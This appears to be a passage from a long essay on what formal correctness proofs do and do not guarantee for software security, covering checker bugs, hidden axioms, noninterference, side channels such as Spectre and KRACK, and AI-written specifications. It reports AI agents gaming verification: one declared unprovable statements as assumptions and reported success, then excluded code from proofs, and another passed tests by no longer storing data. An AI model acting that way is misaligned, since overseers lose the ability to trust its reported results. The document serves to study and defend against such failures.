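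AI systems are also getting better at finding this kind of mistake. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (December 2026) compared four ways of using language models to look for logic errors. One is to have the model try to prove a program correct and to examine where the attempt fails. In *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler*, Faisal (2026) reports that Claude tried to prove that Rust code without the keyword "unsafe" cannot access invalid memory. It found dozens of counterexamples, including a five-line program that reads memory after releasing it. The compiler bug that allowed this was more than seven years old. Claude also found over 100 flaws in the Linux component that checks whether a small program can safely run inside the kernel.

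Both of these are more complicated than a proof checker, but they do a similar job because they accept or reject programs according to logical rules. The same search might therefore find flaws in Lean or Rocq.

Still, a bug in a checker doesn't create a bug in the proven program. If an honest author proved `store` correct by sound steps, the theorem is true however many flaws the checker has, and an attacker who finds one gains nothing against `store`. The danger is that a flaw lets the checker accept a false proof. An honest author could trigger the flaw only by bad luck, but an AI system under pressure to get its proof accepted might find it by trial and error.

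The main protection is to check every important proof again with a different program. Lean can export a finished proof as a list of elementary steps that other people's checkers can read. De Moura's slides describe the result as having no single point of failure. A false proof would have to exploit a bug in each checker. Two checkers written by different people are unlikely to contain the same programming mistake, although they could share a misunderstanding of the logic they implement. Lim and colleagues also count the operating system, the hardware and the compiler for OCaml (the language of Rocq's checker) in the trusted base, which is a reason to run the second check on a different kind of computer.

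### Hidden assumptions and altered theorems

An author who wants to cheat has easier methods than breaking the checker. One is to assume what needs proving. In Lean, anyone can declare a new axiom:

```lean
axiom helper : ∀ n : Nat, n < 16
theorem in_bounds (n : Nat) : n < 16 := helper n
```

The first line declares as an axiom that every natural number is smaller than 16. The second uses this false axiom to prove that the index in `store` always stays inside the buffer. Lean correctly accepts both, because the theorem follows from the axiom. In a file of a million lines, a reader would probably miss the axiom.

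Lean can list all the axioms a theorem depends on, and a reader can take in the list in a minute. Gaps in a proof appear there as an axiom called `sorryAx`. *PerMIT* (2026), a design for protecting the long-term memory of AI agents, comes with such a list. It shows no `sorryAx` for the main theorems, but some of the additional checks also rely on Lean's program for evaluating expressions, which is far larger than the checker.

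AI agents do use such shortcuts. *The Prover Is the Judge* describes an agent that could not prove some of the required statements for an encryption scheme, marked them as assumptions, and reported success. A human reviewer noticed, and the instructions now forbid this. Later the agent began to exclude code from the proof, which had much the same effect. The engineers could not ban all exclusions, because some code, such as networking code, has to be excluded.

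The other easy method is to prove a different theorem. Tolmach and Klaus give an example from a set of tests for programs that translate mathematics into Lean. The input contained the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). The translation made x a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the translated claim has no counterexamples and is true. The same trick works for software. It is easy to prove that `store` is safe "for every message whose length is both above and below 16", but the proof is worthless because no such message exists.

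Langley (2026), in *We have proof automation now*, notes that once the statement is right, only the existence of a proof matters, not its contents. (He adds that very large proofs can exhaust a checker's memory, and that well-organized ones are easier to update.) The person or AI writing the proof must therefore have no control over the statement. In AlphaProof Code, a person guides one agent to write the specification, then approves it. Other agents search for proofs, and the system accepts a proof only if Lean checks it against the approved version. Anthropic and Theorem generate the statement mechanically from the program so that Claude cannot weaken it.

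But Claude can repair the program, so it could also cheat by making the program exit immediately, which would guarantee that it never crashes. The pipeline therefore penalizes changes to the library and gives credit for proving which inputs a change affects. The developers also log and audit all changes.

### Malicious programmers and swapped binaries

A proof can protect users even from the person who wrote the code. Nothing in the derivation about `store` mentions the programmer's intentions. Suppose a malicious contributor adds the line

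```c
if (n == 16 && msg[0] == 'x') s.admin = 1;
```

so that a 16-byte message starting with "x" makes its sender an administrator. The specification says that `store` changes nothing outside the buffer, so the theorem is now false, and a sound checker will accept no proof of it. The contributor can hide the line in clever code that every reviewer misreads, and the proof will still fail. For AI-written code this is especially useful, since users don't have to know whether the AI system that wrote it was trustworthy.

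How much protection this gives depends on the specification. The added line does not crash or touch invalid memory, so a "no crash" theorem of the kind Anthropic and Theorem proved would still hold. Such proofs rule out memory errors, whether accidental or deliberate, but they rule out few backdoors because a malicious programmer can still do anything the specification permits.

A malicious programmer can also work below the level of the proof. The brightness patch for the photo editor was correct as source code and did its damage through the compiler. In a 1984 lecture, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described a more extreme version, in which a compiler inserts a backdoor whenever it compiles the login program. It also copies this behavior into each new version of itself that it compiles, so no source code contains any trace of it. An attempt to prove the machine code correct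 would fail in both cases if the specification rules out the unwanted behavior.

Finally, attackers can get people to install a different program from the one that was proven. In 2024, a contributor who had spent about two years gaining the maintainer's trust put a backdoor into liblzma, the library whose decoder Shlyakhtun and colleagues have since worked on. The backdoor's machine code was hidden in files that looked like test data, and a script included in the release archive but not in the public source repository inserted it during the build. A proof about the decoder's source code would still have been valid.

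The theorem should be tied to particular bytes, so that users can check that they are running the software that was proved. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and if the hash function is good, nobody knows how to make a second file with the same fingerprint. If the proof concerns a binary, its publisher can release the binary's hash, and users can compare it with the hash of their installed file. If the proof concerns source code, users need a reproducible build, meaning that anyone who compiles the source gets exactly the same bytes. Whatever makes the comparison on the user's machine, such as the code that starts the computer, becomes part of the trusted base.

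### A checklist for a complete proof

No proof can do without assumptions, because even a theorem about a chip's circuits is about a model of the chip. At most, "complete" can mean that the proof covers all the software involved and that its authors have written down every other assumption, with a reason to believe it. That would require the following:

1. **A statement that people have reviewed.** It includes every precondition and limit, such as a maximum input size, and the reviewers did not write the proof.
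2. **Evidence that the statement has content.** At least one realistic run satisfies its conditions, and the proof fails when someone puts a known bug into the program. Google DeepMind did a test of this kind with two old bugs.
3. **Every permitted use.** The theorem covers all sequences of calls that the rules allow, and several threads at once if the program has them.
4. **Machine code.** Either the theorem is about the binary, or a proof connects the binary to the source.
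5. **All the code in the process.** This includes libraries, startup code and hand-written assembly. Zellic and V12 went furthest here for an ordinary application, while seL4 still leaves out its startup code and assembly.
6. **The operating system.** It has a proof of its own that matches what the application assumes, or the application's proof allows for everything the system might do.
7. **A tested processor model.** Engineers have compared it with the actual type of chip, and it accounts for caches and for devices that write to memory directly.
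8. **No unexplained axioms.** The list is public and short.
9. **At least two independent checkers.** They run on a clean copy of the proof and compare its statement with the approved one.
10. **A match with what is installed.** The deployed file has the same hash as the proven one, and every update goes through the whole list again.

None of the projects described here meets all ten conditions. An application running on seL4, with its own proof down to machine code, would come closest, but the kernel's startup code and assembly would still need proofs, and the model would have to be extended to the caches.

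## Which security properties and which attackers does a correctness proof take in?

Even a proof that met all ten conditions would establish only what its theorem states. A program can be functionally correct without being secure, that is, without preventing an attacker from doing or learning certain things.

### A proven program that reveals a secret

Suppose a bank's chat service uses the repaired `store` to prepare its replies. It stores each reply in the 16-byte buffer and then sends the customer the whole buffer. Alice asks for her PIN, and the service stores the 16 bytes `Your PIN is 4071`. Bob logs in next, and the service stores the 11 bytes `Hello, Bob!`. Bob receives this:

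`Hello, Bob! 4071`

`store` worked correctly both times. Its specification requires every byte after the message to keep its old value, so the end of Alice's reply must stay in the buffer. The service is also memory-safe.

Integrity means that attackers cannot change data without permission, and confidentiality means that they cannot learn it without permission. Availability, a separate property, means that the system keeps responding. The theorem about `store` provides some integrity, because no message can change the administrator byte, but it provides no confidentiality.

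### Noninterference

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, introduced noninterference, the standard way to define confidentiality. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group can see.

To write it as a formula, let w be a sequence of commands, each labeled with the user who gave it. Let out(w, u) be what user u sees after w, and let purge(w) be w without the commands of group G. Then G does not interfere with group G′ if, for every w and every user u in G′,

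out(w, u) = out(purge(w), u).

In the bank example, G contains only Alice and G′ only Bob. After both have used the service, Bob sees `Hello, Bob! 4071`. If we delete Alice's request, Bob sees the greeting followed by five zero bytes, because C fills global variables with zeros when the program starts. The two outputs differ, so the service violates noninterference.

The same formula can express integrity. If G is a group of attackers and u reads a file, it means that no attacker can change what u reads there.

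Noninterference is too strict for some programs. A login page violates it, because whether the page accepts a guess depends on the secret password. A realistic policy therefore has to specify which information may flow. Goguen and Meseguer keep the policy separate from the description of the system, because different organizations need different policies. Their approach leaves out what users can infer from information they are allowed to see.

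### Why one run is not enough

A single run in which `store` writes a wrong byte shows that `store` is incorrect. But we can't tell from the message `Hello, Bob! 4071` alone whether anything leaked, since 4071 might be Bob's place in a queue. To find out, we have to compare this run with one in which Alice had a different PIN.

Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, built a general theory on this difference. They model a system as the set T of its possible runs. An ordinary property is a set P of acceptable runs, and the system satisfies it if T ⊆ P, meaning that every run is acceptable. A hyperproperty is a set H of acceptable systems, and the system satisfies it if T ∈ H. One version of confidentiality is the hyperproperty that for any two runs t and t′ in T,

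if t and t′ look the same to the attacker at the start, they look the same to the attacker throughout.

Existing proof checkers can handle such statements. One method is to build a program that runs two copies of the original side by side with different secrets, and to prove that everything the attacker can see stays equal in both copies.

### The refinement paradox

A program refines its specification if the specification allows everything the program can do. If T is the set of runs the specification allows and T′ is the set of runs of the program, then T′ ⊆ T. Ordinary properties carry over from the specification to the program. If P is the set of runs that satisfy such a property, then T′ ⊆ T and T ⊆ P together give T′ ⊆ P. Confidentiality may not carry over, which researchers call the refinement paradox.

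Suppose the bank's designers specify only that a reply begins with the right message and that the remaining bytes can be anything. This design appears to protect Alice's PIN because it allows the same set of replies whatever her PIN is. Bob might see 4071 after the greeting, but the design allows that reply even if her PIN is a different number. The service built on `store` correctly implements the design, since old bytes are allowed after the message, but those bytes give Bob Alice's PIN.

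Clarkson and Schneider give an even smaller example, a system that outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit, choosing freely among the three. It satisfies the policy that its possible outputs do not depend on the secret. A system that always outputs the secret bit correctly refines the first but violates the policy.

Specifications often leave choices open. The seL4 specification originally let the scheduler pick any program that was ready to run. If the C code had based that choice on another program's secrets, the functional correctness proof would still have held. To prevent such leaks, engineers can remove from the specification every open choice whose result an attacker could observe, or prove confidentiality directly for the finished program.

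### What seL4's information-flow proof added

The seL4 team proved integrity in 2011, two years after functional correctness. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues (2013) then proved confidentiality in *seL4: from General Purpose to a Proof of Information Flow Enforcement*. In their setup, the kernel divides programs into partitions with separate memory and fixed turns on the processor. A policy lists which partitions may send information to which others.

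The theorem compares two states of the system that look the same to a partition p, to the scheduler, and to every partition that is allowed to send information to p, directly or through others. Everything else can differ, including the secrets of the remaining partitions. The theorem is that after any number of steps, the two states still look the same to p. So p cannot learn anything about those secrets, at least through what the model describes.

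The team proved this for the abstract specification and used the functional correctness proof to extend it to all 8,830 lines of C. Because of the refinement paradox, they first had to remove the choices in the specification whose results programs could observe. That took about 23 of the project's 51 person-months, nearly as much work as the confidentiality proof.

The proof also revealed information leaks that surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. Programs use kernel objects through capabilities, unforgeable tokens that grant access. The kernel destroys an object when someone deletes the last capability to it. A program that deleted its own capability might therefore be able to tell whether another partition still held one. The functional correctness proof had not exposed this leak, because the kernel was behaving exactly as specified. The team therefore required whoever sets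 up the system to keep a spare copy of each such capability where no program can delete it.

Apart from a new scheduler and one minor simplification, seL4's C code stayed the same. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the proof did not make the kernel more secure. But it gave users strong evidence that the kernel can keep partitions apart, and it showed them how to configure the kernel to do so.

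### What "for all" ranges over

An attacker model lists the powers of the attacker that a security proof covers. Readers can find it in the theorem, after the words "for all".

Many correctness theorems are claims about a program's inputs. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes proofs of this kind for SymCrypt, the cryptographic library in Windows and Azure. They show that the code implements a mathematical specification for all inputs that satisfy the stated preconditions. This covers attackers who choose the input data, but not attackers who can make the surrounding program violate a precondition.

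Software that remembers earlier calls needs a theorem about sequences of calls. The functional correctness theorem for seL4 has this form. If A is the abstract specification and C the kernel's code, then for every starting state s and every sequence e of events,

states C can reach from s by e ⊆ states A can reach from s by e.

The events include kernel calls, interrupts and ordinary memory accesses by programs, so the theorem covers an attacker who makes harmless-looking calls in an unusual order.

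For messaging apps, researchers usually assume that the attacker controls the network. In the Dolev–Yao model, the attacker can read, block, change, replay and invent messages, but cryptography is perfect, so nobody can decrypt a message without the key. Other models instead limit the attacker's computing time. *From Specs to Apps* (Said, Morio and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in models of Signal and WhatsApp Web, a Dolev–Yao attacker can neither learn the first secret two users share nor impersonate one of them. The proofs assume stated limits on which keys the attacker has stolen. The researchers then monitored the real apps to check that they followed the models, but this check covers only the runs they observed.

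A security property proved for one part of a system may not hold for the whole system. Chaudhuri and colleagues proved post-compromise security for the part of Signal that keeps renewing keys, but the models by Said and colleagues reproduce a known counterexample to that property for whole conversations. The results are compatible because a conversation can use several sessions, and the software that creates and selects them weakens the guarantee.

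The attacker in seL4's confidentiality theorem runs programs on the same computer. Murray and colleagues assume that once the system has started, all programs outside the kernel are malicious, work together, and know the kernel's code and configuration. Whatever instructions these programs execute or kernel calls they make, they cannot learn information the policy withholds from them. The theorem assumes a single processor core and hardware that nobody has tampered with.

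A proof that covers one of these attackers may not help against another. Signal's protocol can withstand a Dolev–Yao attacker, but malware on the phone can still read the messages after decryption. seL4's theorem doesn't help if a network attacker tricks a program into sending its own secrets over a connection that the policy allows.

### Timing, Spectre and Rowhammer

None of these four theorems covers side channels, which are leaks through timing, power use or shared hardware and not through the program's outputs. The following function compares a guess with a secret 16-byte password:

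```c
int check(const char *guess, const char *secret) {
    for (int i = 0; i < 16; i++)
        if (guess[i] != secret[i]) return 0;
    return 1;
}
```

It correctly returns 1 if all 16 bytes match and 0 otherwise. But it stops at the first wrong byte, so it takes slightly longer when more of the first bytes are right. An attacker who can measure this tries all 256 values of the first byte, keeps the slowest, and moves on to the next byte. This takes at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses, while trying every password could take 2^128. (Real measurements are noisy, so the attacker has to repeat each guess many times.)

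Premise 3 of the argument for proofs, that every exploit of the given class violates the specification, is false here. The specification does not mention time, so this exploit does not violate it. Even very ambitious proofs often leave out such leaks. According to *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code*, Google DeepMind's proofs about Signal do not cover timing or power use.

The Spectre and Meltdown attacks, which researchers disclosed in January 2018, exploit the way processors save time by running ahead. A processor guesses whether a condition will be true and starts on the next instructions before it knows. If the guess was wrong, it discards the results, but the data it loaded may stay in the cache, a small, fast memory. Consider this line, where `i` and the bytes in `buf` are never negative:

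```c
if (i < 16) x = table[64 * buf[i]];
```

According to the rules of C, this code never reads past the end of the 16-byte `buf`. In a Spectre attack, the attacker first supplies many valid values of `i`, so that the processor predicts the condition will be true. The attacker then supplies a value of `i` for which `buf[i]` is a secret byte elsewhere in memory. The processor reads the secret byte, uses it to load an entry of `table`, and then discards both. The entry stays in the cache, where the attacker can identify it by timing later accesses and so learn the secret byte. Meltdown similarly let programs on affected processors read the kernel's memory before the processor enforced the rule against it.

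A proof that a line of code is memory-safe remains valid in its model, where the processor never executes instructions speculatively. *High-Assurance Cryptography in the Spectre Era* points out that machine-checked proofs about cryptographic code traditionally use such a model, even when they prove that the code has no timing leaks.

The Rowhammer bit-flipping attack makes premise 2 false. In 2015, researchers at Google used it to flip bits in the tables that determine which memory a program may access. This gave an ordinary Linux program control over all of the computer's memory. Proving the kernel correct would not have prevented this, since the tables changed without the kernel writing to them.

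### Proofs that include timing

Cryptographers deal with timing leaks by writing constant-time code, in which neither the instructions executed nor the memory addresses accessed depend on secrets. For `check`, the loop can combine all the differences and test the result only at the end:

```c
int diff = 0;
for (int i = 0; i < 16; i++)
    diff |= guess[i] ^ secret[i];
return diff == 0;
```

To prove that code is constant-time, researchers extend the model so that every run also produces a list of the instructions executed and the addresses accessed. They then prove that any two runs with the same public inputs produce the same list, even if their secrets differ. This is a form of noninterference in which the attacker sees the list.

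Ordinary correctness tools may not support such proofs. The engineers in *The Prover Is the Judge* could prove functional properties for all inputs, but they had to check constant-time execution with separate testing tools. A compiler can also turn constant-time source code into machine code that is not constant-time, so proving the property for the machine code is safer.

Verified Garbage (2026) is an experimental cryptography library that includes every algorithm the Python library pyca/cryptography uses. Its developers, long-time maintainers of widely used cryptographic libraries, had language models write all of it in assembly code for six instruction sets. Lean proofs show that the assembly code computes the specified algorithm and is constant-time. The language models can therefore try complicated optimizations, because Lean will reject a proof for any version that breaks either property.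 People still have to review the specifications of the algorithms and the models of the instruction sets, which language models also drafted.

These processor models describe instruction sets, which define what each instruction does to registers and memory. Many different chips share an instruction set, and it does not determine which instructions a particular chip executes ahead of time, what its caches contain or how much power it uses. A constant-time theorem at this level can rule out branches and addresses that depend on secrets, but not leaks from the way a chip carries out the same instructions. The Hertzbleed attack of 2022 exploited such a leak. Some processors change their clock speed according to how much power they use, which depends on the data they process. The attack used the resulting timing differences to extract keys from constant-time code.

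The rest of the application can also expose a constant-time library's keys, for example through a bug that lets an attacker read the memory it shares with the library. In *Robust Constant-Time Cryptography*, Kolosick, Shivakumar and colleagues (2025) protected libraries against such bugs with a slowdown of generally under 2%, or under 4% if the protection also covers Spectre-style reads.

### Leakage contracts and time protection

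Software developers cannot prove much about leaks unless they know what the hardware may reveal. A leakage contract specifies this precisely. For example, a contract might allow a processor to reveal every memory address it accesses, including those it accesses while running ahead on a wrong guess. Developers then prove that this information does not depend on secrets, and the chip's designers must ensure that the chip reveals nothing more. Researchers have proved that fast versions of ChaCha20 and Poly1305, two algorithms that protect web connections, are constant-time even when the processor runs ahead.

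Nasrabadi, Künnemann and Nemati (2026) combine leakage contracts with the Dolev–Yao model. Their attacker controls the network and runs a program on the victim's computer to observe the cache. *Automated Side-Channel Analysis of Cryptographic Protocol Implementations* (2025) applies the same approach to the machine code of WhatsApp Desktop. It also looks for leaks in the protocol itself, such as visible differences in how the program handles errors.

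New hardware can violate a contract that older hardware satisfied. For instance, researchers have studied processors that skip a write to memory if the value is already there. The time this saves depends on the data, so code that was constant-time on older chips could start to leak. A proof may therefore no longer apply after a hardware upgrade.

Making every program constant-time would be impractical, so an operating system can instead try to stop programs from observing one another's timing. Murray and colleagues list several ways to do this in seL4. The kernel can empty the caches whenever it switches partitions, or give each partition its own part of the cache. It can also refuse kernel calls near the end of a partition's turn, because a late call can delay the next partition. seL4's developers later combined such measures under the name time protection. Time protection also makes every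 switch take the same amount of time, so that programs can't learn anything from how long it takes to empty the caches.

These measures work only for hardware that the kernel can divide or reset. In 2013, Murray and colleagues doubted that anyone could remove all timing channels from ordinary hardware, and thought the best one could do was slow them down. How much that helps depends on the size of the secret. At one bit per second, a 128-bit key leaks in about two minutes, while a one-gigabyte database would take about 250 years.

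## What if the specification is wrong or leaves something out?

The specification gap is the difference between what a specification requires and what users need for their security. Many specifications leave out timing because timing properties are hard to prove. People also leave out properties by accident or write them wrongly, and a proof checker detects neither mistake.

### Four ways to prove the wrong thing

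Some requirements are so obvious that nobody writes them down. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, describes a coding agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data. The new version passed its tests. A proof would not have helped either, unless the specification had required the database to keep the data it received.

People also state properties wrongly. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that finds the first position of a number in a sorted list. In the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30, the first 20 is at position 1, counting from 0. A specification that requires only a position containing 20 would also accept position 3. A similar mistake could matter in a firewall that applies the first rule matching a packet. If the specification lets the lookup return a later match, the firewall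 might let in a packet that an earlier rule blocks.

A theorem can also be true only because its assumptions never hold. Suppose someone worried about negative lengths proves that `store` changes nothing if n < 0. The proof is trivial because n is unsigned and cannot be negative. The theorem is therefore true even of the original `store`, which has no length check. If a caller passes −1 to that version, C converts it to 4,294,967,295 on most machines, and the loop writes far beyond the buffer.

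A specification can also fail because its conclusion is trivially true. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives an example based on the theorem that a continuous function on a suitable set has a highest point. The theorem says that there is a point at least as high as every other point. Swapping the order of "there is" and "every" produces a statement that for every point there is some point at least as high, which is true of any function because each point is at least as high as itself.

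Finally, the model may not match the program. The ZooKeeper service coordinates groups of servers, which elect a leader by voting. Tolmach and Klaus describe an AI-written model of it that stored the votes in a set, so a server's old vote stayed there after the server cast a new one. In the real code, the new vote replaces the old one. A proof about this model could be about elections that never happen in the real system.

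If the model differs from the program, premise 2 of the argument for proofs is false. If the specification is incomplete, wrong or empty, premise 3 is false, because an exploit then doesn't have to violate the specification.

### The Wi-Fi handshake

WPA2 is the protocol that most Wi-Fi networks used for well over a decade. When a phone joins a network, it and the router already share a secret, usually derived from the Wi-Fi password. They then exchange four messages:

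1. The router sends a random number.
2. The phone sends a random number of its own. Both sides can now compute a session key from the two numbers and the shared secret.
3. The router confirms that it has the key. The phone installs the key, which means that it starts encrypting with it.
4. The phone confirms, and the router installs the key too.

In 2005, researchers published proof sketches for the core of this handshake, concluding that an attacker cannot learn the session key and that the phone and the router can each be sure of the other's identity. At Mathy Vanhoef's doctoral defense in July 2016, someone asked him whether WPA2 was really secure. He answered that it seemed so, since it had a proof and 14 years without attacks, according to his slides for *KRACKing WPA2 by Forcing Nonce Reuse* (2017). A year later, he and Frank Piessens published KRACK, the key reinstallation attack.

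The attack exploits the way WPA2 encrypts packets. The phone numbers its packets, computes a stream of bits s from the key and the packet number, and combines s with the packet p to get the encrypted packet c = p ⊕ s. (The symbol ⊕ means that two equal bits give 0 and two different bits give 1.) If the phone ever uses the same number twice with the same key, it uses the same s twice. Then

c ⊕ c′ = (p ⊕ s) ⊕ (p′ ⊕ s) = p ⊕ p′.

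The key has dropped out. An attacker who can guess one of the packets, which is often easy, can compute the other.

The attacker makes the phone repeat its packet numbers by sitting between it and the router and blocking message 4. When message 4 doesn't arrive, the router resends message 3, as the standard requires. The phone then installs the same key again, which resets its packet number to zero, so its next packets reuse earlier numbers. With one of WPA2's encryption options, the attacker can also forge packets in both directions.

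KRACK did not refute the proof, because the attacker never learned the session key and the phone and the router were still communicating with each other. But the proof's model left out the step where a device installs the key. The missing property was that a device never resets its packet numbers under the same key, and nobody could have added it to a model without that step.

The first repairs were also flawed. Vanhoef and Piessens argued only informally that their countermeasures worked, and the standards body, IEEE, adopted slightly different ones. In 2018 Vanhoef and Piessens found new variants of the attack that got past both sets of countermeasures. Some of these variants used a feature that lets a device sleep to save power, which had seemed irrelevant to security.

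Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, built the first model detailed enough to show these attacks. It includes key installation, repeated messages and sleep mode. They also had to weaken the usual Dolev–Yao assumption of perfect cryptography, under which an attacker gains nothing from repeated packet numbers. Their software found the attacks when they left out the countermeasures. After they added the later countermeasures, it proved that the session key stays secret and the handshake is authentic. Finding the attacks is a good reason to believe the proof, since it shows that the model can represent attacks of this kind. However, the proof covers the design, not the code in any particular phone, and the standard they modeled has more than 3,000 pages.

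### How well do AI systems write specifications?

Experts used to spend months writing specifications. If AI systems are to prove most of the world's software correct, they will probably have to write many of the specifications too.

Agarwal and colleagues measured this for Verus, a tool that verifies programs in the language Rust. For 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site, they asked AI agents to specify which inputs are valid and which outputs are correct. They then ran each specification on examples with known answers. Many of the difficult examples came from contestants trying to break one another's programs. A specification passed only if it classified every example correctly. With a budget of $2.50 per problem, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 77.8% of the problems, GPT-5.3-Codex on 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 on 51.1%.

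The agents wrote specifications that left out assumptions about the input, accepted wrong outputs or rejected correct ones. Yet they could often solve the problem itself. Agarwal and colleagues had GPT-5.3-Codex write ordinary programs for 187 problems it had specified wrongly, and it solved 153.

In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had an agent built on GPT-5.2 translate 227 statements from university mathematics textbooks into Lean. The agent could search Lean's library and compile its drafts. Of its translations, 87.2% compiled, but two AI judges accepted only 57.7% as faithful. Human reviewers confirmed most of the judges' rejections. Tolmach and Klaus cite 89.5% and 60.5%, apparently from an earlier version of the paper.

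One rejected translation concerned a set of matrices that contains the inverse of each of its members. Lean's library defines the inverse of a matrix that has none as the zero matrix, so that the operation always returns something. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore met the conditions, which made the translated statement false. The translation looks right to anyone who doesn't know this convention.

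Access to compiler errors raised the share of translations that compiled by 49 percentage points on average, but 22 of those points were translations that the judges rejected. An agent that keeps changing a statement until it compiles may also change what the statement means.

Newer models do much better. Without tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 produced translations that compiled 94% and 96% of the time, and GPT-5.2 accepted 83% of each model's translations. Claude Opus 5.5 then reviewed the 54 rejected translations, including its own, and GPT-6.1 Sol checked its reviews. They classified only 4 as translation errors. But nobody reviewed the accepted translations, and the models may have seen the textbooks in training. Textbook theorems also have a settled meaning, which many software requirements lack.

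Translation can also go wrong when the original statement is false, because the translator may silently correct it. In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) took 12,784 steps from correct mathematical solutions and altered each one to make it false. Eight AI systems translated both versions into Lean, and another system tried to prove or refute the results. If it could prove the translation of a false step, the translator had corrected the mistake. The earlier claim about 3ˣ = 5 is one of these cases. All four specialized translators often corrected mistakes, and those best at translating correct steps did so most. General-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, did so much less.

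*LeanSide* (2026), a system that checks students' proofs, shows the same pattern. Experts judged its translations unfaithful for 2% of correct steps but 18% of incorrect ones. If a company's software requirements contradict each other, an AI system may likewise quietly repair them when it should report the contradiction.

AI systems can also write a specification by reading the code. *SysMoBench* (2025), the source of the 46% agreement with real code mentioned earlier, tests how well they write formal models of eleven real systems. The AI systems tested did well on a simple lock but poorly on the Raft code in Etcd.

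Code is a risky source for a specification because it may contain the bug that the proof is supposed to find. Someone who read only the original `store` might specify that it copies n bytes to the addresses starting at the buffer, which is what the buggy version does. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) gave language models the requirements together with incorrect code. The models wrote a valid specification that matched the requirements for only about a quarter of the incorrect programs. When a specification wrongly let the faulty code pass, it was usually because the code had misled the model, and less often because the specification was too weak.

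### Do attackers gain from cheap reasoning here?

An attacker exploiting a specification gap has to work out what the program's users expect and then find an input that violates that expectation. Anthropic studied almost the same task in its December 2026 work on logic bugs, which are violations of rules that are often unwritten. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws in macOS* that the researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 the unrepaired code for 21 past bugs from four widely used programs, including the database SQLite. They counted a bug as found if the model submitted an input on which the old and repaired versions behaved differently.

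In one set of trials the model had to infer the violated rule from the code, and in the other the researchers told it the rule.

| Method | Bugs found without the rule | Bugs found with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing the code | 11 | 20 |
| Attempting an informal correctness proof | 8 | 21 |
| Fuzzing with AI assistance | 0 | 1 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 | 13 in review, 2 confirmed |

(Symbolic execution treats inputs as unknowns and solves for values that lead to a given result.)

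Fuzzing did badly because a logic bug usually doesn't crash the program, so a fuzzer has no sign that anything went wrong. A model that reads the code can guess what the code is meant to do. This ability is improving quickly. In code review without the rule, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 1 of the bugs, Claude Opus 4.5 found 5, and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. In separate tests, the researchers found previously unknown bugs in macOS and other systems.

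Cheap AI reasoning does help attackers here. None of these programs had a full correctness proof, but a proof would rule out such a bug only if its specification included the rule that the bug breaks. If that rule is missing, an attacker can search for the bug in proven code as in any other code.

The table also gives defenders some hope, because knowing the rule made a great difference, and the people who build a program are more likely than an outsider to know its rules. They can also use AI to look for rules they forgot to write down. In a 2025 project, Anthropic built an agent that infers a program's intended properties from its comments and function names, then tests whether they hold. Developers can add the rules they find to the specification and prove that the program follows them. But they need to find every rule that matters, because an attacker needs only one that they missed.

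### Is the specification short enough to check?

Supporters of verification have a good reply. A specification is often far shorter than the code, so defenders can concentrate their reviewers on it. For example, the main requirement for the Lean version of zlib fits on one line:

decompress(compress(x)) = x.

Even this line is incomplete, because a "compressor" that returns its input unchanged satisfies it. The line also covers only files the compressor produced, but an attacker can send a file made by hand.

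Sorting is the best case for the reply. If the input is a list a and the output a list b, the specification has two parts:

- b[i] ≤ b[i+1] for every position i except the last;
- every number occurs in b exactly as often as in a.

If someone forgets the second part, a routine that always returns a list of zeros passes. With both parts, only one output is possible for each list of numbers, so there is no room for a wrong answer. A fast sorting routine can run to hundreds of lines, and anyone can review these two. (They set no limit on running time, which an attacker may be able to exploit.)

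The main sentence of a compiler's specification is just as short: the compiled program may do only what the source program is allowed to do. But it relies on definitions of the source language and of the processor's instructions, which can take thousands of lines. Many projects can share these definitions, so reviewing them carefully is worth the effort. The sentence doesn't require the compiler to keep constant-time code constant-time. It also doesn't limit what the original `store` may do with a 17-byte message, because C leaves the result of writing outside an array undefined.

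For an operating system, the saving can be modest. In 2009, seL4's abstract specification had about 4,900 lines, compared with 8,700 lines of C.

A web application is the hardest of the three. *No Room for Bugs* (Hellerstein, 2026) distinguishes universal properties, such as memory safety, from those particular to one program, such as "every voter can only vote once". Most of the properties a web application needs are of the second kind. On a clinic's booking site, for example, patients may see their own records, and parents may see their children's, up to some age. Receptionists may see appointments but not medical notes, and a doctor who leaves the clinic should lose access, except perhaps to unfinished reports. Each rule is a separate decision, and every new feature adds more. A full specification might be about as long as the code.

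The clinic could instead prove that its software follows a few short rules, such as never showing a patient another adult's notes. This would be valuable, but someone still has to choose the rules. Whether the parents of a 16-year-old should see her records, for example, is a choice that no proof tool can settle. Fedorin (2026), in *So You Want to Build a Mainstream Formally Verifiable Language*, points out that whether a specification serves its purpose usually depends on the world outside the program, so a better programming language can do little to ensure that it does.

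### Finding the gaps before an attacker does

Human review is the obvious remedy, and it works best if the reviewers understand both the notation and the program's purpose. AI reviewers are cheaper but miss errors. When Agarwal and colleagues had GPT-5.3-Codex judge its own specifications, it approved 49 of the 191 that were wrong. Adding a second model helps less than one might expect, because different models tend to make the same mistakes. Geoffrey Irving, who is otherwise optimistic about verification, cautions that AI-written specifications give only partial confidence.

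AI reviewers also become less useful as specifications improve. Suppose a share e of specifications is wrong, and a reviewer misses a share m of the wrong ones and objects to a share f of the correct ones. Zhang and colleagues note that the share of its objections that are justified is

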